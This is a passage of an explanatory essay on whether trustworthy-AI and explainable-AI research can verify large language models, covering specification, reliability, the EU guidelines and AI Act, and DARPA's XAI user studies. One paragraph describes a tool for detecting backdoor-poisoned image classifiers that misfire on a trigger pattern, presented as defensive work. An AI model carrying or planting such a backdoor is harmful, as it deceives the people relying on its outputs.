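# Trustworthy AI and Explainable AI as Ways to Verify Large Language Models

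## What would it mean to verify a large language model?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and produces text in reply to what a person types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to write software, summarise contracts and ask about their health, and in some of these uses a wrong answer can hurt someone. Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices have long faced the same worry, and their established practice is to write down what the system must do, then gather evidence that it does so. Verification is the part of that practice that compares the system with the written requirements. Trustworthy AI and explainable AI, two research programmes of the 2010s, set out to make neural networks, the technology underneath language models, safe to rely on. Whether their methods can verify a language model depends on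 what such a model is and what there is to check.

### The model as a function

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. It consists of layers of small units called neurons, loosely inspired by biological brains. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a fixed offset, and usually applies a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. With inputs 3 and 4, weights 0.5 and −0.25 and an offset of 0.1, the output is 1.5 − 1 + 0.1, or 0.6. Almost all of a large network's computation consists of repeating these steps billions of times.

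Training algorithms set the network's weights; nobody writes them by hand. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the algorithms adjust the weights whenever the network makes mistakes on its examples, until performance improves. When training ends, the developers freeze the weights, and the network becomes a fixed function that gives the same output for the same input every time, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

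In a language model the input is a text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The output is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary, for what comes next. To write a reply, the software around the network picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply $y_1 \ldots y_k$ to a prompt $w$ is therefore a product:

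$$P(y_1 \ldots y_k \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(y_i \mid w, y_1 \ldots y_{i-1})$$

If a model gives the token "400" probability 0.6 after a question about ibuprofen, and then gives "mg" probability 0.9, its reply begins "400 mg" with probability 0.54. Multiplying token probabilities in this way gives the probability of a string, so *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) treats the vocabulary as an alphabet and the model as a probability distribution over strings of its letters.

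The phrase "the model's answer" is slightly imprecise, because a prompt yields a distribution over responses and the user sees one sample from it. This matters for safety because a person who tries a prompt once will almost certainly see nothing wrong if its chance of producing a dangerous reply is one in a thousand. If a thousand people each try it once, the chance that at least one of them gets a dangerous reply is about 63%.

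### Verification, validation, testing and reliability

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to answer nurses' questions about drug doses. Somebody has to write a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. One clause might be that no reply to a question about paracetamol for an adult recommends more than 4 grams in 24 hours.

Strictly, verification means showing that the model meets the specification for every input in a stated set, here some agreed class of questions. Validation means checking that the model and the specification itself serve their intended purpose. A model could be verified against the paracetamol clause and still fail validation. The clause allows 4 grams, which is too much for some frail or very light adults. A model that answers every question with "ask the pharmacist" would also satisfy the clause, because it never recommends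 more than 4 grams, but it would be useless on the ward.

SEBoK, an online handbook of systems engineering, describes verification as showing that "the system was built right" (*Verification (glossary)*) and validation as showing that "the right system was built" (*Validation (glossary)*). *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that validation requires knowledge of the user and the setting, while verification does not. A developer who has never met a nurse could therefore verify the dosing model, but would need to know the ward to validate it.

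Testing is a procedure. For example, the hospital might run the model on 2,000 chosen questions and have a pharmacist score the replies. NIST classes testing as one of many methods of evaluation, and verification and validation as goals an evaluation may have, so a test can serve either goal. Testing amounts to verification if the stated set of inputs is small enough to test in full and each input has only one possible reply. Otherwise, a perfect score shows only that those 2,000 replies were correct, and any claim about other replies is an inference from the sample.

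Reliability is the probability that the system performs as required over a stated range of use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) quotes an international standard with a similar definition, the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Most people would call a dosing model very reliable if it correctly answered 9,999 of every 10,000 questions nurses ask, even though the claim "it always answers correctly" is false. That figure depends on the conditions of use as well as the model. If patients' relatives start typing the questions, they will word them differently and leave out different details, so the reliability may change.

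A model can score well on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, and still be unreliable in practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

In the strict sense, verifying a language model means covering every input, but people use "verification" and related terms more loosely. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, allows the objective evidence for verification to come from an inspection or a document review, without a proof. The glossary of *Software is infrastructure* (2025) uses a separate term, "formal verification", for using mathematics to prove or disprove a system's properties. Usage has not settled for AI either. In August 2026, alongside *The TEVV-Athlon Framework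 for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification. These differences in usage probably explain much of the apparent disagreement about whether anyone can "verify" a language model. A documented review is certainly possible, but verification in the strict sense is much harder.

### A claim about every input

Agarwal and colleagues write the strict claim in one line:

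$$\forall w \in D:\; R(M(w)) = 1$$

The claim is that for every input $w$ in the set $D$, the output $M(w)$ has the property $R$. Here $M$ is the model, and $R$ is a check that returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if not. A language model's output is a distribution, so $R$ has to be a condition on that distribution, for instance that replies recommending more than 4 grams have a total probability below one in a million. Alternatively, the hospital can make the software always take the most probable token, so that each prompt has a single reply to check. Either way, one prompt in $D$ that fails the check disproves the claim, so testing can prove it only by covering every prompt in $D$.

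A large language model is hard to verify because its set of possible inputs is vast, few of the properties people want from it have a formal definition, and its weights are numbers that don't show why it produces a given output.

The size of $D$ is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and every prompt is exactly ten tokens long, about the length of a short question. Each position has 100,000 possible tokens, so $D$ contains $(10^5)^{10} = 10^{50}$ prompts. A computer that checked a billion prompts per second would need $10^{41}$ seconds, more than $10^{23}$ times the age of the universe. For prompts of a thousand tokens, roughly the length of a long email, there are $10^{5000}$ possibilities.

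Choosing prompts more cleverly does not avoid this problem when the verifier has access only to the model's outputs. Agarwal and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, any sound verifier (one that never declares a false property proved) with only this access needs a number of queries proportional to the size of $D$. Suppose the verifier skips one prompt. Another model could give identical outputs on all the prompts tested and a lethal dose on the one skipped. The verifier cannot tell the two models apart, so it cannot soundly declare either of them safe.

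Verification may still be possible, because a proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking each one. For example, $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number $n$ because it equals $n(n+1)$, and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even. The bound on queries applies only to a verifier that can't look inside the model, whereas proof methods for neural networks use the weights to reason about many inputs at once. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this requires $D$ to have a structure that a short description can capture, such as a pattern or a logical constraint, rather than being every string up to some length.

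The hospital could also shrink $D$. Suppose the only permitted question is "What is the maximum daily dose of X for Y?", with 500 drugs and four age groups. That makes 2,000 prompts, and if the software always takes the most probable token, a computer can test them all in an afternoon. This would verify the software for every prompt in $D$. But if a nurse types "max paracetamol 78yo bad kidneys??", which is not in $D$, the guarantee doesn't cover the reply. How useful a proof is therefore depends on the choice of $D$. The main attraction of a large language model is that people can type anything, and the sets that are easy to verify tend to leave out most of what they type.

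### Properties without a formal statement

Even with a manageable $D$, somebody has to write $R$. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), most verification efforts need a specification that reflects the requirements, largely regardless of technique. For some programs, the specification is trivial to write. A sorting program is correct if its output is in order and contains the same items as the input, and a computer can check both conditions.

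The paracetamol clause is harder to program than it looks. "Take two 500 mg tablets every four hours" comes to 6 grams a day, but a program that searches for numbers above 4 next to the word "grams" would miss it. To catch it, $R$ must interpret free text and do the arithmetic. The obvious candidate is another language model, but then that model's correctness must be verified too. A dose limit is also among the most precise requirements people have for a language model. They also want replies that are honest, helpful and suitably cautious, and no one has a formula for any of these. NIST accepts that some requirements are hard to state as precisely as verification needs, and that evaluation may never fully settle heavily debated objectives, such as some concerning ethical behaviour.

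Training does not fill the gap, because it has a similar problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a developer who trains a model to predict the next word ultimately wants a product that gives accurate and helpful information, and that these two aims only partly align.

A formal statement can also be precise but wrong. Amster and Baker (2026), in *claimcheck*, study this problem in ordinary software, where formal specifications are well established. They note that proving a program satisfies its specification does not show that the specification captures what its author meant, and that this risk grows as language models write both the code and the specifications. They assembled 3,234 pairs of a plain-language requirement and a formal statement, across four formal languages, each labeled as matching or not. Their method for spotting mismatches beat a single request containing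 both texts by 8.2 to 9.8 points of macro recall (the share of cases correctly identified, averaged over the categories). Researchers can therefore measure and improve the match between a requirement and its formal version, at least for programs, but checking that match is a matter of validation, which a proof of the formal version does not provide.

### Knowing the weights and understanding them

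The remaining difficulty concerns the inside of the model. In one sense, nothing inside a language model is hidden from people who hold its weights. They have every number that determines its behaviour and, with enough computing power, can compute its output for any prompt. Some developers let anyone download the weights.

In a conventional dosing program, a programmer can point to the line that compares the daily total with the limit. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, let users see which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. A language model may well respect the daily limit for paracetamol, but it has no such line or rule to inspect. It has billions or trillions of weights, and according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it represents information across its neurons in a highly distributed way, so researchers often cannot trace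 how a particular input leads to a particular output. A system is usually called opaque when no person can follow how it gets from input to output. Opacity differs from secrecy, because a model can remain opaque even after its weights are published.

It is not obvious how much opacity matters for verification. The proof about $n^2 + n$ worked because somebody saw a structure in the expression, and a person who sees no structure in a model's weights cannot argue that way. But a computer can sometimes produce a valid proof that no human finds illuminating, so understanding is perhaps not the only way to establish a claim about inputs nobody has tried. At present, neither approach gets very far with the largest models. NIST regards formal verification of large models as "not generally achievable". According to the international report, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable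 assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas mature safety-critical industries often must meet numerical thresholds.

### Two programmes and what they produce

Trustworthy AI is the research and policy programme that lists the properties an AI system must have to deserve trust and looks for ways to assess them. The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines contain one such list. NIST has another, which includes safety, security, privacy and fairness, with validity and reliability as the basis for the others.

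Explainable AI research tries to make models' decisions understandable to people, either through the design of the models or through methods added to them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a well-known project under that name. A typical method marks the words or pixels that most influenced an output.

The two programmes have produced proofs of robustness, fairness audits, test scores, highlighted words and written rationales. Few of these are meant to establish the universal claim over $D$, but a result that falls well short of verification can still be evidence of reliability, provided that a reliable model would be more likely to produce it than an unreliable one. An explanation that reads equally well beside a fatal dose and a correct one does not meet this condition, however clear it is. Which of the programmes' products are evidence that a language model is reliable, and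 how strong is that evidence?

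## What did the trustworthy AI programme promise?

Much of the trustworthy AI programme's vocabulary comes from the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in June 2018 to draft ethics guidelines. Smuha (2019) recounts this history in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group's 52 members came from companies, universities and civil society, and they presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019. The guidelines promise less about verification than their title suggests. Computer scientists who took up the same theme promised more and explained more explicitly what fulfilling those promises would require.

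### Seven requirements and a checklist

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and socially. It mostly sets aside lawfulness and turns ethics and robustness into seven requirements: technical robustness and safety, transparency, accountability, human agency and oversight, privacy and sound management of data, fair treatment of different groups of people, and the well-being of society and the environment.

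Not all of these are properties of a model, so even perfect verification of the model would cover only part of the list. Technical robustness and safety includes accuracy and reliability, which concern what the system outputs, so one could at least try to write a check $R$ on the output $M(w)$. Accountability includes redress when something goes wrong, which no reply from a dosing model could provide, because redress depends on the hospital having a working complaints process.

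The guidelines came with an assessment list, which organisations tried out from June to December 2019. The group published the final version, known as ALTAI, in July 2020. It is a self-assessment checklist for developers, and many of its questions are about what they have done, such as whether they have taken steps to monitor and document the system's accuracy. A developer could truthfully answer yes to that question whether its dosing model is wrong once in a million replies or once in ten.

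The guidelines also discuss technical methods, including testing and validation. The group wrote that traditional testing is not enough because AI systems are non-deterministic and depend on context, and some failures appear only with realistic data. It recommended monitoring the model during training and after release, testing the components as well as the whole system, using several metrics, and employing "red teams" who deliberately try to break the system. This advice is sensible, but the guidelines don't specify what results a system must achieve to pass.

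The group wrote that a system can be trustworthy only if people can understand why it behaved as it did. It conceded in the same passage that this was still an open challenge for neural networks, so the guidelines, read literally, made trustworthiness depend on an unsolved problem.

### Adding the data to the proof

Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, came to the subject from formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that hardware and software behave as intended. In *Trustworthy AI* (2021), Wing starts from the traditional task of showing that a model satisfies a property:

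$$M \models P$$

Here $M$ is the system to verify, such as a program, and $P$ is the property to prove, such as that the program never deadlocks (its parts never get stuck waiting for one another). When whether $P$ holds also depends on the system's environment, engineers add a description of that environment, $E$, and prove $E, M \models P$. If $M$ is a printer driver, $E$ might be a model of the operating system.

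For machine learning, Wing proposes to state the assumptions about data explicitly:

$$D, M \models P$$

In the strict claim about every input, $D$ was a set of prompts. Wing's $D$ can be a probability distribution, which also describes how often each prompt occurs. Call it $\mathcal{D}$ to keep the two apart. If the software always takes the most probable token, the hospital's claim might then become:

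$$\Pr_{w \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[R(M(w)) = 1\right] \ge 0.9999$$

This reliability claim means that if nurses' questions arrive with the frequencies in $\mathcal{D}$, at least 9,999 in 10,000 get an acceptable reply.

A single distribution is too narrow, though, because next winter's questions will differ from this summer's. Wing suggests proving $P$ for a class of distributions, but not for every possible one. A claim about every distribution would have to hold for those that put all their weight on a single prompt, where the probability above is either 0 or 1. One failing prompt would then refute the claim, so the hospital would again have to verify every input.

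Someone therefore has to describe the unseen data and decide which distributions to consider. Wing points out that this looks circular, because the assumptions needed to describe unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model. If they are, any mistakes in them will also affect a proof that relies on them. One solution is to check the description of the data with separate statistical methods. Another is to start with a description small enough for a person to inspect, then refine it step by step, changing the model or the property where necessary.

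Neither is easy for a language model. Many statistical models have only a few parameters, such as the mean and variance of a normal distribution, but no small set of parameters describes what people type. Language models themselves are probably the best available descriptions of the distribution of text, which makes the circularity worse.

The proposal also requires new proof techniques, because the model and many of the properties involve probabilities and real numbers, while traditional tools mostly handle discrete logic. It also requires a formal statement of the property $P$. Wing says that some desired properties, such as transparency and ethics, have not been formalised and perhaps cannot be, so verification "will be limited to what can be formalized". Wing presented the same formulation in a June 2025 lecture, also titled *Trustworthy AI*, and the notes still list how to specify unseen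 data as an open question. The proposal is best read as a research agenda, since it sets out what a proof would have to contain but does not yet provide one.

### Certification plus explanation

Another version of the promise borrows from cars and aircraft. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed 202 papers and organised them around a formula:

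$$\text{Trustworthiness} = \text{Certification} + \text{Explanation}$$

The plus sign means "and", so users can trust a system if an authority has certified it and any of its behaviour can be well explained.

Certification happens before a product goes on sale. The manufacturer shows an authority, such as the European aviation regulator, that the product's behaviour meets a set of high-level requirements. Huang and colleagues expected two kinds of technique, verification and testing, to supply the evidence for neural networks. Verification would establish whether a property holds, ideally with a proof, and return a counterexample if it does not. Where a proof was not possible, they accepted a statistical guarantee, which bounds the possible error. Testing would run the network on many chosen cases, which takes less computation but does not provide a proof. They did not count attacks, which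 search for inputs that fool a network, or defences against them as certification. They thought neither provides clear evidence of assurance, since an attack may fail only because the attacker was not very good.

Explanation continues as long as the product is in use. A car has a manual that describes its normal behaviour, and investigators can find and report the cause of an unexpected failure. For neural networks, explanation was meant to give the reason for a particular output, such as the refusal of a loan. If the dosing model recommended a fatal dose, the hospital would want to know what in the question or the model had led to it, and which other patients might be at risk.

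Certification and explanation meet different needs, and success at one does not make up for failure at the other. Even an excellent explanation of an accident comes too late to prevent it. Huang (2022) later moved explanation partly into certification. *Towards Certification of Deep Learning* lists it as one of five ingredients of certification, with falsification (the search for failures), verification, enhancement (better training) and reliability assessment. Huang argued that certification needs correct explanations as well as correct classifications. An image classifier that identifies a cowboy hat from the wrong pixels is right for a reason that may not hold in the next picture.

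The reliability ingredient comes with a definition that fits Wing's proposal well:

$$\lambda = \int I(x)\, Op(x)\, dx$$

Here $I(x)$ is 1 if input $x$ makes the network fail and 0 otherwise, and $Op(x)$, the operational profile, is the probability that $x$ is the next input. The result $\lambda$ is the probability that the network fails on the next input. In practice, Huang proposes dividing the inputs into cells, estimating a failure rate $\lambda_i$ for each, and averaging these rates, weighted by how often inputs fall in each cell.

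Suppose 95% of the nurses' questions are routine and the model fails on 1 in 10,000 of them, while the other 5% concern unusual patients and it fails on 1 in 100. Then $\lambda$ is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 failures per 10,000 questions. If unusual patients come to make up 20% of the questions, the rate rises to about 21 per 10,000, although nobody has changed the model. No mixture of the two can have a failure rate above 1 in 100, so a bound that holds for every cell lets the hospital make a claim about a whole class of distributions, which is what Wing asked for. But if a cell contains a few very dangerous prompts that the estimate missed, the bound can fail when people ask those prompts more often.

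Huang concluded in the 2022 talk that no single method could certify deep learning and that none of the five ingredients was mature. In a later talk, *Algorithmic Perspectives on Machine Learning Safety*, Huang added that human experts may find it impossible to write a complete specification.

### Claims that outsiders can check

A hospital that buys a language model usually has neither the weights nor the training records, so it also has to decide how far to believe the developer. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and many colleagues argued that published principles were not enough, and that developers should make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out false and that outsiders can support or challenge with evidence. Unlike "We take safety seriously," the claim "Fewer than one in 10,000 replies to nurses' dosing questions is unsafe" is verifiable,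 provided somebody outside the company can check it.

The report recommends ten mechanisms to make such checking possible. The institutional mechanisms include third-party audits, red teams, payments to people who find faults, and a shared record of incidents. The software mechanisms include audit trails and interpretability research, and the hardware mechanisms include more computing power for academic researchers who want to test companies' claims.

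"Verifiable" has the looser meaning here, since an auditor can check the claim about nurses' questions by scoring a sample of replies. But the approach has a great practical advantage, because it can start before anyone has a proof method for large models. Unlike proofs, it also addresses a developer's incentive to publish only flattering results.

### What would count as robust, and as transparent?

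Robustness is the requirement with the clearest mathematics. Huang's later talk defines it, for an input $x$ such as an image, roughly as follows:

$$\forall r:\; \|r\|_2 \le c \;\Rightarrow\; \left|P(\hat{y} \mid x + r) - P(\hat{y} \mid x)\right| \le \epsilon$$

Altering the image by any $r$ of overall size at most $c$ changes the probability that the network gives to the label $\hat{y}$ by at most $\epsilon$. This is a form of local robustness, because it concerns changes to one given input.

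The definition does not apply directly to a language model, because one cannot add 0.01 to a word such as "paracetamol". The natural replacement for $r$ is a rewording that keeps the meaning, such as changing "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a 78-year-old with kidney disease?" to "max paracetamol 78yo bad kidneys??". The hospital could take a sample of real questions, have pharmacists approve 50 rewordings of each, and count the questions for which every version gets the same dose. This count is much stricter than an average over all the rewordings. If each rewording has a 99% chance of leaving the dose unchanged, and the chances are independent, only about 61% of the questions will get the same dose for all 50.

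Whether a change should matter depends on the task. Wing gives the example of a dent in a car door, which a system that spots cars on the road should ignore but one that inspects new cars at the factory should detect. Likewise, the dosing model should ignore a spelling mistake but react when "adult" becomes "six-year-old". A model that recommended 6 grams of paracetamol to everyone would be perfectly robust to rewording and still give wrong doses. The hospital therefore needs three measurements: whether the doses are right, whether they stay the same when they should, and whether they change when they should. Good results on all three would be evidence that the model is reliable for questions like those in the sample. Researchers have built trustworthiness benchmarks that test several such properties together.

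Transparency is harder to measure because the guidelines divide it into traceability, explainability and communication. Communication is the easiest to check, by reading the product's documents to see whether they tell users that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. For traceability, an auditor could pick 1,000 past replies and try to reproduce each from the stored prompt, model version and settings. Reproducing all of them would be valuable after an accident, but it would not show that the model is safe, because a harmful model's replies can be reproduced just as easily.

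Explainability needs at least two measurements, and neither shows how often the model is wrong. The first tests whether the explanation matches what the model did. If the model says it lowered the dose because of kidney disease, the tester can delete the kidney disease from the question and see whether the dose goes up. This can expose a false explanation, but passing the test doesn't establish that the rest of the explanation is true. The second tests whether explanations help people. Suppose nurses review 200 replies, 20 of which are dangerous. If they catch 12 without explanations and 18 with them, and reject no more of the good replies than before, the explanations have made the ward safer. Explanations can also make the ward more dangerous, if they lead nurses to accept more of both the good and the dangerous replies.

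### The charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who helped to write the guidelines as a member of the expert group, criticised them sharply in "Ethics washing made in Europe", an April 2019 article in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. "Ethics washing" means using talk about ethics to look responsible and put off binding rules. Metzinger called the guidelines deliberately vague and complained that they used rhetoric to cover over difficult problems, such as explainability. Industry had far more seats in the group than ethicists did. Metzinger had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state, but the final text dropped the term. He also argued that only people can be trustworthy, which raises the philosophical difference between trusting something and merely relying on it.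 AlgorithmWatch's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* had already objected to the framework in comments on the December 2018 draft.

Metzinger's complaint was mainly political. Research by SE-ML, a project on software engineering for machine learning, supports the more practical complaint that the guidelines name virtues without saying how to test for them. Its researchers analysed the guidelines, found no specific actions for the people who build AI systems, and extracted 14 working practices from other literature to fill the gap. However, the European Commission's 2019 communication, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, reports that stakeholders had welcomed the guidelines' practical nature. Both may be right, since a company can find a checklist useful even if it doesn't show whether the company's model works.

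The main reply to Metzinger, who himself called the guidelines the best available anywhere despite their faults, is that they were a first step towards law. The European Commission acknowledges that the group's work largely inspired its White Paper of February 2020, and the AI Act followed in 2024. Article 5 of the Act restored some of the red lines by banning certain practices outright, including some forms of social scoring, although the Act does not apply to military systems. This is a fairly strong answer to the charge that the guidelines served to avoid regulation, but it does less to address the complaint about missing tests, because that depends on what the law requires developers to measure.

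### The AI Act and its missing standards

The EU AI Act's duties on accuracy, robustness and transparency mostly apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output. The Act does not give figures for how accurate, robust or transparent a system must be.

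As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI for employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. The hospital's dosing model would probably belong to this group, as a medical device. The amendment attributes the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. It also clarifies that if a model of system reaches the market before the deadline, providers can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until they significantly change its design.

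A language model not built into a high-risk product falls under separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The most capable models must undergo evaluation, including adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply, but under the amended Act, following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Another transparency duty requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and the grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026. Such a label shows that a machine wrote a reply, but not whether the dose in it is correct.

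Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general words into engineering requirements. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them, and the European Commission reviews each one before listing it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. According to the Commission's standardisation request, authorities then presume that a high-risk system conforming to a listed standard meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft whose public enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary.

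EN 18286 was the first standard to be published, in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, records that it became applicable on 14 October. A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as published and the transparency standard as still in development. The published standards do not include one on accuracy or robustness. iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1* give planned publication dates of 12 January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard and 30 May 2027 for the logging standard.

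EN 18286 covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as giving organisations a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and a clearer way to show that they conform with Article 17 of the Act. A company can therefore meet the standard without showing that its model's answers are correct.

Starting with process is defensible, since aviation authorities also rely heavily on records of how a manufacturer developed its software, and flying is very safe. But the process they inspect includes tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that exercise it. The developer of a language model can document the training data and the test results, but an inspector could not trace the 4-gram limit to any line of code.

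## What did the explainable AI programme promise, and do explanations help people catch errors?

DARPA ran its explainable AI programme, known as XAI, from May 2017 to 2021. Earlier AI systems such as MYCIN could already print the steps of their reasoning. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the printed steps fell short of what users needed, and the systems handled real-world complexity poorly. Neural networks and other learned models performed much better but had no such steps to print.

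### What DARPA promised users

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) described the user of an opaque system as having to wonder why it made a decision and whether to believe it. With an explainable system, the user would be able to say "I know when you succeed", "I know when you fail" and "I know when to trust you".

The programme was meant for end users, people who depend on a system's output but didn't build it. DARPA had in mind an analyst who decides which items flagged by a program deserve a report, or an operator who decides which missions to give a drone. A nurse using the dosing model is in the same position.

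This promise was ambitious because a nurse who knew when the dosing model fails would in effect know which questions it answers correctly, which is close to what verification is supposed to establish. The nurse could use the model safely even if it failed often, by ignoring it in those cases. However, DARPA did not ask for a proof, and Gunning and Aha wrote that researchers must judge explanations by how well they help people, which requires psychological experiments.

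The programme pursued three strategies. Interpretable models have a structure people can read, such as a short list of if-then rules learned from data. Deep explanation modifies a neural network so that it learns features people can name, or trains a second network to explain the first. Model induction treats any model as a black box, varies its inputs, and fits a simpler model to the resulting outputs. LIME, a popular method that estimates how much each word or pixel contributed to a single output, works this way.

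DARPA wanted several strategies because it expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha drew a graph that showed deep learning as the most accurate technique and the hardest to explain, and decision trees as the least accurate and the easiest to explain. They called the graph "notional" because it illustrated an impression rather than measurements.

Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory acted as evaluator. The evaluation framework compared people who used a system with all of its explanations, with only some of them, and with none. A control group used a standard system that could not produce explanations. This is a good design because a team might have changed its model to make it explainable, and comparing the new system only with the standard one would not separate the effect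 of the new model from the effect of its explanations.

### Explanations in place of source code

The programme treated verification mainly as a task for developers. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, a later manager of the programme, put "System V&V" (verification and validation) on a timeline of a system's development, along with acceptance testing and regulatory review. One of Turek's examples was a tool from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare that shows people selected examples to teach them how an algorithm detects collapsed lungs on medical images. Turek listed verification and validation by developers among the tool's uses. In a user study, radiologists predicted the algorithm's answers better than they predicted the condition itself. Being able to predict the answers is useful to a developer, but someone can do so perfectly without knowing whether the answers are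 right.

Another tool, from Carnegie Mellon University, helped people find "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to give wrong answers when a certain pattern appears in the picture. Turek reported that a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. This is fairly direct evidence that explanations can help specialists find a hidden fault, although a classifier could still be poisoned even if they found nothing.

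Yoav Hollander, a verification engineer, had proposed a broader use on the Foretellix blog in August 2016. Engineers who verify ordinary software can read its source code to see which cases the program treats differently, and therefore which ones to test. When a test fails, they can look for the faulty line. A neural network's weights are little help in choosing tests or finding faults. Hollander hoped that explanations could partly replace the missing code, as "pseudo source code".

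Hollander suggested four uses for explanations, illustrated here with the dosing model. Engineers could count how many of their tests had explanations that mentioned kidney function, and write more if there were only a few. A program could flag every reply about a kidney patient whose explanation didn't mention the kidneys. After a dangerous reply, engineers could use the explanation to decide where to look for the cause. And if explanations divided the model into parts, engineers could perhaps verify each part separately.

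Hollander also saw the main weakness of this plan, which was that an explanation might not reflect how the system reached its answer. One early system labelled a photograph as a Laysan albatross and cited the bird's wingspan, hooked yellow beak and white belly. As Hollander understood it, the explanations came from a separate network that had learned from people's descriptions of birds, while the classifier might have relied on the water in the background. Hollander called these "pseudo-explanations" but thought verifiers could still use them.

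That seems right for choosing tests and for debugging, where a misleading explanation wastes an engineer's time but the tests still run on the real model. The claim is harder to accept for automatic checking. If a separate system writes the explanations, a program that finds "kidney disease" in every one of them provides evidence about that system, but possibly none about the doses.

Hollander added that verifiers would like a written description of how the system behaves in every case, but that this was probably too much to ask. Explanations of single outputs do not provide such a description, so even in Hollander's plan they were an aid to testing rather than a substitute for proof.

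### The programme's own user studies

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, and the other 10,800 worked through the experiments alone, for instance on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. According to Turek, users preferred systems that gave decisions with explanations to systems that gave only decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for the explanation to help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Turek also said that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, which would partly fulfil the programme's promise, but the slides don't include effect sizes.

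*From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, gives more detail about the work of one team, at Oregon State University. In an experiment, 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game, tried to predict its next move at 14 points, and then described how it made decisions. Some saw maps of what the AI was attending to, some saw bars showing the rewards it expected, some saw both and some saw neither. Only the group that saw both described the AI significantly better than the group that saw neither. Predictions were erratic in every group and showed no sign of improving with practice.

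The team then changed what people did with the explanations by adapting the US Army's after-action review, in which soldiers compare what they expected to happen with what happened and work out why. Participants predicted the AI's decision, watched it, studied the explanation and wrote down what they had learned. They found more of the AI's reasoning flaws, and raised fewer false alarms, than people who had the same explanations without the procedure. Both groups had explanations, so the result is better evidence for the procedure than for the explanations. It is encouraging for auditors, who can spend an hour on a handful of decisions, but a nurse on a busy ward doesn't have that much time.

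### An apartment with three bathrooms

If explanations help people notice errors, a fully transparent model should help the most. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple model. Its shortest version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount. Some participants saw these figures, while others saw only the predicted price. Both groups saw the same prediction for each apartment, so any difference in their estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

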